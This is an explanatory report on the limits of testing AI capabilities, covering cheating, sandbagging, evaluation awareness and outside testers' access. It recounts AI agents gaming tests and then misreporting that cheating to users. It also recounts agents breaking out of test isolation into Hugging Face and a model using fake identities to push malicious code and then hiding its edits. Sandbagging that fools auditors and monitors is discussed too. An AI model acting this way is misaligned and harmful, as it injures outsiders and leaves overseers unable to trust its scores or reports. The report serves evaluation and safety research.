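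Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calls the model's low rate of spoken awareness unnerving, given how often it cheated. METR took some comfort that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported one incident in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

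One way to separate the two explanations is to vary how much a scenario looks like a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes, even if it never mentions testing. Apollo proposed this after its work on GPT-5.

### What testers gain from a model's reasoning

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model was unable or unwilling to give the right one, but the reasoning behind it may differ greatly. A model that tries three approaches and gets stuck has probably reached its limit, while one that finds the answer and then decides to give another has not. METR's AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, for example, looked for signs of deliberate underperformance.

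This method works best when a model has to reason to hide its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could use clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect the clue's use. Deciding which questions to fail, and how to fail them believably, may be similarly demanding. The method offers much less protection against a model like Cedar, which underperformed out of trained habit.

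AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much testers can miss when they can't read a model's reasoning. AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often played down or left out its cheating in messages to the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. In separate tests, AISI placed the model in the middle of an attempt to sabotage safety research. The model actively continued the sabotage in only about 1% of runs, but in 76% of those runs it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user. Monitors with access to the reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only actions, especially when they had the raw text instead of a summary.

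Developers can help keep this evidence useful by not training models against their written reasoning, since punishing a model for bad thoughts in its reasoning may only teach it to leave them out. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training. Even so, written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, because GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

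## What happens when models cheat or act outside the test?

When a model cheats, its score is no longer a reliable measure of its ability and can be too high or too low. In June 2026, METR couldn't get a usable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The next month, models that were trying to pass hacking tests attacked a real company and real people.

### How cheating distorts a score

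METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its expected limits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

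Testers may overrate a model if they count attempts in which it cheated as successes, and underrate it if they count them as failures, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It cheats in six, solves the task honestly in two and fails honestly in two. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success and 20% if it counts as failure. If it had never cheated, its rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%.

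Discarding the six attempts leaves two successes out of four, or 50%. That estimate is sound only if the model would have done as well in the discarded attempts as in the others, but a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse. All of these figures also depend on testers catching every cheat, since any they miss will count as an honest success.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

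METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its basic ReAct scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
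| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The two larger estimates are well beyond METR's longest tasks. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The interval is therefore so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimate of 11.3 hours looks the most reasonable, but its interval doesn't account for the possibility that the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

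METR still had to judge how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research.

As with Mythos 5, the reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol came mainly from the existing trend and from the developer, so it would have been weak if the model had not followed that trend.

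METR believes the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore have given METR more usable data, though a model can still ignore rules it has understood.

### How often models cheat, and whether they admit it

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines five models on hacking tasks. AISI counted any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating, and did not prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run.

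All five models cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

AISI treats figures for cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer and attacked systems that were not their targets, including the ones they were running on.

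GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating stood out in METR's tests but not in AISI's, where its rate was close to those of OpenAI's two earlier models. How much a model cheats evidently depends on the test as well as the model. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, though five models from two companies are too few to rule one out. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

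When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin writes that most would not admit to having done anything wrong. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model that believes it is allowed to search the web isn't lying when it calls a search acceptable, but its answer is no more useful than a lie to a tester who needs to know whether the score is valid.

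The models' written reasoning was also an incomplete guide to their cheating, because they often cheated without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. These reviews take time, and AISI worries that pressure to keep up with faster releases could make them hard to do properly.

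In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and looked for the solutions to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models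 and datasets, might have the solutions, and broke into its systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that were supposed to work separately had turned the software service into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents were involved over a week. The agents developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it.

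Much of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the benchmark's public scoring code also checked how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's own version did not include that check.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

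OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed major training runs and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It also began to require monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever an evaluation gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its existing monitors had not been running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the warning had not reached the people handling the later security problems.

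The incident also shows that a benchmark score can badly understate hacking ability. Before it, no OpenAI model had correctly solved any of 198 ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. Meanwhile, agents stuck on test problems were finding unknown flaws in real systems. A tester who saw only the failures would have missed much stronger evidence of what the models could do. The agents had pooled their work, so this evidence shows what a large group could do together, not what one agent could do in a single attempt.

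### Claude Mythos 5 targets real people

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

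In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left messages and accounts online that agents in later runs found and used, so the runs were not fully independent tests.

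AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and shut down all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's test setup was partly responsible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The unsolvable task in AISI's cheating study and the unsolved ExploitGym tasks fit the same pattern, in which models that can't find a legitimate solution try increasingly drastic ones. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear with earlier models that this was necessary.

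Evaluators may not notice such behaviour at the time. After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the model access to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

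### Would the truth have stopped the model?

During the original test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were part of the exercise, better information might have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet so that the model could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would cause harm and whether it was within the scope of the task.

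The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

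Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, accepting poor arguments that let it continue. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. In many other runs, it attacked without considering real-world harm.

The experiment has limits. The model may have noticed signs that the continuation was simulated, and people normally put instructions in a prompt, not in the model's summary of its own work. But the result still shows that testers can't rely on telling a model that a target is real, or on the model saying the right thing when asked.

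Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to real use.

### Realistic tests and safe ones

A real attacker can use the internet to download tools and research a target, so a test without internet access may understate what a model can do. With access, a model can look up solutions, which may inflate its score, or reach people who never agreed to take part. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

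Cutting models off from the internet helps only if they stay offline. OpenAI's agents broke through their barrier, and the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases were online by mistake. Leaving some of a model's normal safeguards on may also help. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. If the scores models earn without cheating don't drop under those conditions, testers could make some evaluations much safer and still measure what they intended to.

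AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three promised changes and could resume most evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work.

The first change was tighter control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of allowing by default. The second was monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. Third, AISI now designs tests to limit the damage if a model tries to exceed its instructions. This includes checking that the intended solution works. Such checks are hard to get right, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed.

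Testers can also replace the internet with a convincing imitation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. This protects outsiders, but the results become less informative as models get better at recognising tests. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

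## When does a failed attempt show that a capability is absent?

A failed attempt is good evidence that a capability is absent if the testers were at least as good at using the model as anyone who might misuse it, and the model was doing its best. To get from "the testers failed" to "nobody will succeed", one has to assume that:

- the test task is no harder than the real one;
- the testers are at least as skilled, patient and well funded as any attacker;
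- the model was not underperforming, on purpose or otherwise;
- nobody will find a better way to use the model after the test.

All of these assumptions can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were stuck on test problems while they were breaking into real companies. gpt-oss scored zero on biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. GPT-3 had been available for many months before anyone showed how much step-by-step reasoning improved its performance.

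Testers must also have thought of the threat. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. If a developer can't justify them, Barnett and Thiergart would halt development.

### Standing in for the attacker

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the most detailed account of when these assumptions hold. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper limit on some measure of harm, such as the number of hidden flaws a model could slip into a company's code each month. Testers build a similar task, get the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolate to the real setting.

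Such a limit has to cover both the danger that a person could get more out of the model than the testers did and the danger that the model could do something in real use that it never did in the test. Redwood Research calls covering the first "human-bounding elicitation" and covering the second "generalization-bounding elicitation". In both cases, testers use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the real thing. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and a version of the model that they have pushed to behave as dangerously as possible stands in for the model in real use.

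Whether the human stand-in is good enough depends mostly on how its labour and skill compare with an attacker's. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and is probably more skilled. The team can't match everyone who tinkers with AI models, but it can also read about any better techniques those people publish, so it can keep up with a lone attacker.

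The comparison is much harder when the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that the abilities of the best state hackers are classified, so testers don't know what they would have to match. Testers can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, but those advantages disappear if somebody steals the model's files.

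### When is prompting enough?

Testers who only prompt a helpful-only model also need to argue that it isn't underperforming. Redwood Research suggests first listing the ways it could. The model might be sandbagging, or it might have kept some aversion to harmful tasks. It might also be imitating people. For example, when told to fool a detector, it might write what a person would write instead of working out what would fool the detector.

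The testers then argue that training the model to be helpful-only removed most of these habits. This is plausible for a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would show up during that training if it included some dangerous tasks. It is less plausible for a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks, since the training may not have included those tasks. The testers therefore have to argue separately that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely.

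Developers could argue that a model isn't sandbagging by showing that it can't come up with a strategy for doing so, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. Sandbagging may also be hard to keep up, because odd scores on a few tasks may stand out, and the developer's ordinary efforts to improve the model will tend to train away underperformance on many tasks.

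This argument was stronger when Redwood Research made it, because models then could barely reason about sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra can now sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushes it to. Normal-looking mistakes are also weak reassurance, because Cedar fooled the auditors in the auditing game by making the mistakes of a smaller model. For some abilities, such as a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool a probe, nobody knows what a normal score would be.

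### When is further training enough?

If testers can't rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they can try to train it away. They then need to show that a model which would sandbag on the final test also sandbags on the training tasks, that the training penalises sandbagging, and that the penalty stops it.

The training tasks may not include the kind of task on which the model holds back. Suppose testers randomly pick five of ten dangerous tasks for training, and the only one about colluding with other AI systems is left for the final test. A model that holds back only on collusion would go through the training unchanged. Oak escaped the auditors in much this way. Adding collusion tasks to the training set would help, but it might also teach the model to collude.

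A model might also behave differently when it imitates an example than when it writes its own text. Language models can often recognise their own text, so a sandbagging model could imitate good examples during training and then underperform again when it writes on its own. One proposed remedy is to insert human-written passages into the model's own work at irregular points, so that it can't predict when it will next be imitating a person.

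For the penalty to work, somebody has to recognise or demonstrate good performance. Redwood Research thinks this requirement may become a serious problem only when models are far better than people, because people can spend a week checking what a model produced in five minutes. But models can also be good in ways that people aren't. On METR's RE-Bench research problems, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to copy the experts could make it worse.

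Even a good training signal can fail to remove the underperformance. The testers may have too few examples. If a model underperforms only rarely, correcting this hardly improves its average result, so training may not remove the habit. A model could also have abilities that its training never directly produced, such as learning from experience over a month of use, and testers might not know how to train for them. Redwood Research is less worried about exploration hacking, because a supervisor can often tell the model which approach to try and check that it does.

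Redwood Research considers experiments the best evidence on this question, particularly tests like those on password-locked models. But these models underperform because someone built them to, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might respond differently. Researchers can also only check for abilities they have already seen the model use.

### The verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's low-risk verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is an example of these assumptions in practice. The verdict covered two threats, AI that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that could keep itself running without human help. METR extended it to any model that OpenAI was likely to develop in the next six months, unless progress broke sharply from its trend.

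METR had reason to think its tests were easier than the real tasks. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. To check whether it was drawing out the model's full ability, METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond five million. OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this or OpenAI's other assurances.

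METR looked for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an AI monitor for some and reading others by hand. The monitor flagged seven, and all were false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones. METR described its evidence on sandbagging as weak.

METR extrapolated to allow for future progress. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's time horizons, and assumed that the company might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. Its worst case was the forecast that only 2.5% of the resampled projections exceeded, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR used 20 hours as its upper limit to allow for other ways of extrapolating, and judged that even this would be too short for either threat.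 For example, a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because carefully checking AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

METR's forecast seems to have held for OpenAI. On April 7, 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) put the leader on METR's measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, so no OpenAI model with a published result had reached the forecast's worst case. But METR had already tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's estimate for that model, at least 16 hours, exceeded the worst case, although the margin of error reached well below it. Still, anyone who had applied the forecast to the whole industry would have had little safety margin left after four months.

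### What a run of failures rules out

METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, but five failures are too few to rule out that it would sometimes succeed.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

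p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher success rate, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When n is large, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. METR made five attempts at each project, three with an early checkpoint and two with the final model. The final model's two failures on a project would, by themselves, be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. METR had other reasons to think the rate was low, including the model's results on shorter tasks.

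An upper bound of 1% on the success rate isn't reassuring if many people have access to the model. At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts by users would produce about 100 successes. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 attempts would produce no more than one success on average, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. At $10 per attempt, roughly what AISI paid for its long hacking runs, that would cost $300,000 for a single task.

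The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true across different tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If testers make 30 attempts at each of ten tasks and all 300 fail, they have good evidence about those ten tasks. But because they sampled only ten, the model might still be able to solve up to 26% of similar tasks, whereas the formula would put that limit at 1%.

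No number of failures with one prompt and scaffold says what would happen with a better one. The calculation covers bad luck only.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Testers can learn more from a failed prompt if they measure how close it came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict dangerous behaviour that a small test would miss. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to the prompt shows the dangerous behaviour. Two prompts may each fail when tried once, even though one would work once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Researchers can tell them apart by sampling many answers, or by calculating the model's probability of producing a particular harmful answer.

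The method then looks at the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it often grows in a regular way:

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and use them to predict Q for a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³, or 0.1%. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, multiplying it by three quarters. If that pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^(−1.69), or about 2%. A tester whose 1,000 prompts almost never worked could therefore expect that, if users send 100,000 prompts, one of them will have about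 a 2% chance of working.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

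These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who learn from their failures, and they checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Most of their experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Repeatedly sampling complete answers is more realistic, but they warn that it could be too expensive. For an attack that takes an agent 15 hours, collecting thousands of samples is impractical. The method is therefore better at predicting how often a model's refusals will fail than whether the model can complete a long attack.

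### Can outputs ever be enough?

Testers need to make assumptions to infer a model's capabilities from its test answers. A look-up table that stored only the correct answers to a test would get a perfect score but couldn't answer any other question. A highly capable model that recognised every test question and passed it to a much weaker model inside itself would fail the whole test but be fully capable outside it. Someone who sees only the test answers can't distinguish the table from an expert, or the highly capable model from a weak one.

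No real model works like either of these, but testers could catch the look-up table more easily. New questions would expose it at once, whereas they would expose the disguised model only if it failed to recognise them as part of a test. Success on fresh tasks is thus fairly safe evidence of ability, but how much a failure shows depends on how well the model can recognise a test.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has succeeded. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

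This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't mark the limit of what a model can do. It is weaker evidence that an ability can go entirely unnoticed, since the 5% score had already shown that the model could exploit such flaws. A tester would have missed the ability only by requiring a higher score, such as 50%, before reporting it.

Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about testing for misuse than about testing for harm from models that act on their own. For misuse, testers need to find only what human attackers could find, which is possible in principle, though Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall well short. A misaligned model, however, might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. Fine-tuning wouldn't solve this, because nobody can write training examples for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

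### Margins, trends and repeated tests

Testers don't need an exact upper limit on a model's capability if the model is far enough below the dangerous level. Redwood Research accepts imprecise elicitation as long as a safety margin covers the error, and Davidson and colleagues' "safety buffer" has the same purpose. The margin has to cover measurement errors as well as future improvements. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

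Fast progress soon uses up such a margin. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. A developer that wanted a further fourfold margin would have to stop or add safeguards about seven months earlier than one that didn't.

Steady trends can partly make up for the weakness of individual tests. If a model's score fits the pattern of its predecessors, a large hidden ability is less likely, unless it was hidden in the earlier models too. But trends can't predict a breakthrough, as METR said in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At that point, METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

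Testers can also repeat their tests. Redwood Research suggests that developers assess the risk under current conditions, then test again when scaffolds or training methods improve. This helps most while the developer still controls access to the model and can act on a worse result. Barnett and Thiergart write that retesting after release would be too late for a misaligned model that caused harm during training or internal use.

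Another approach is to test precursors, which are easier skills that the dangerous ability depends on. If breaking into a network requires recovering from a failed command, a model that can't recover can't break in. Testers can also run easier tasks more times for the same budget, which tightens the statistical bound.

The approach requires the precursor to appear well before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this could go wrong. A model might gain the dangerous capability so soon after the precursor that both appear between one round of tests and the next. Or the two might arrive together, for example because a better scaffold improves both. A model that narrowly fails every component task might also pick up what it lacks from the information it reads during a real attack.

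### When there is nothing left to fail

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do something easier than the dangerous task. That argument requires a task the model fails, so it can't be made once a test is saturated, meaning that the model solves nearly every task. The model's ability may then be just beyond the hardest task or far beyond it, and the scores look the same either way, as METR found with Mythos 5.

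Adding new tasks can restore the argument for a short time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. On May 8, just over three months later, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. For 50 tasks of 32 hours each, two successful human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Some attempts would also fail, which would raise the total to about 5,100 hours if the failure rate matched METR's original study and failed attempts took as long as successful ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost roughly $1 million, not including the cost of designing and checking the tasks. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed by one with a 32-hour horizon in that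 time, possibly before the new tasks were ready.

Testers can save most of this money by estimating how long a task would take a person, as METR did for the stargazing program and the adventure game. A failure on such a task is harder to interpret, because METR's estimates can easily be off by a factor of four. A task estimated at 32 hours might take a person anywhere from eight to 128 hours.

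## What would deeper access for outside testers add?

Deeper access would mainly help outside testers learn why a model failed a test. They could remove its refusals, train it to make a full effort and look for signs that it had recognised the test. Deeper access would not solve the shortage of hard tasks, because even a tester with full access to a model learns little from a test it passes easily.

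The evidence that deeper access helps is strongest for fine-tuning and for testing versions of a model that don't refuse requests. There is much less evidence for methods that examine a model's internals. Some of the most useful things outsiders learned in 2026 came from companies' documents and staff, not from the models.

### What each kind of access allows

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They count access to raw reasoning and helpful-only versions as black-box because testers still see only text, although other evaluators would call it grey-box. In their scheme, grey-box access begins when testers can fine-tune the model or see some of the numbers behind its text.

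A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Testers who can see those probabilities can uncover rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it, but a tester with the probabilities could calculate how likely that answer is. This works only for an exact answer the tester has already written down, so it helps little with an attack on a network, which could succeed in many ways.

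White-box access lets testers read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. It also gives them gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. With gradients, a program can search systematically for inputs that bring out a behaviour, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Testers can also alter the activations to trigger behaviour that none of their prompts did. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that black-box tests miss. A developer can offer many of these operations through an API, without giving testers a copy of the weights.

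What the developer tells testers can matter as much as what they can do with the model. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low virology score is easier to believe. If the developer trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, testers can conclude very little from innocent-looking reasoning.

Outside testers could use the developer's own test results to check their elicitation. If the company got a higher score on the same task, the outsiders have missed something. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports and transcripts, METR could have checked that for itself.

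### Which errors could it correct?

Each kind of access helps with a different source of error.

| Source of error | Access that could help | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A helpful-only version | Strong, though such a version may have worse judgement |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Raw reasoning | Good if the model has to think about how to fail; weak if failing is a trained habit |
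| Prompts don't bring out an ability | Fine-tuning | Strong for small models with a known hidden ability; thin for the most capable models |
| The model recognises the test | Activations, and the means to change them | Thin, and mostly about behaviour instead of ability |
| The danger arises before release | Earlier checkpoints and records of internal use | Real incidents show the need; there is little evidence yet that outsiders would catch such problems in time |

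The argument for reading a model's internals rests largely on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model recognised a test but didn't say so, compared with only 0.8% in which it did say so. A tester who could read only the model's text would have missed most of the cases in which the model showed signs of recognising a test.

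Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning instead. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

These results are good reasons to give outsiders the same tools, but the findings about activations come from the developer itself. Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognised a test, so the 6.5% is only as reliable as the methods used to produce it. In the auditing game, the deception probes gave false alarms on harmless double negatives. The experiments also measured behaviour rather than capability, so it is still unclear whether suppressing a model's awareness of being tested would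 raise its score on a hacking or biology test.

Fine-tuning has a better record than probes at revealing hidden abilities. In the auditing game, training on a single correct solution exposed Cedar, while the probes gave evidence in the right direction that was too unclear for the auditors to trust. If a developer will grant outsiders only one more kind of access for capability tests, fine-tuning is probably the best choice.

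### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL) so that testers, companies and regulators can say what they mean by good access:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update to an existing model, or a new model that poses little risk to society.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests and how uncertain the results were. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
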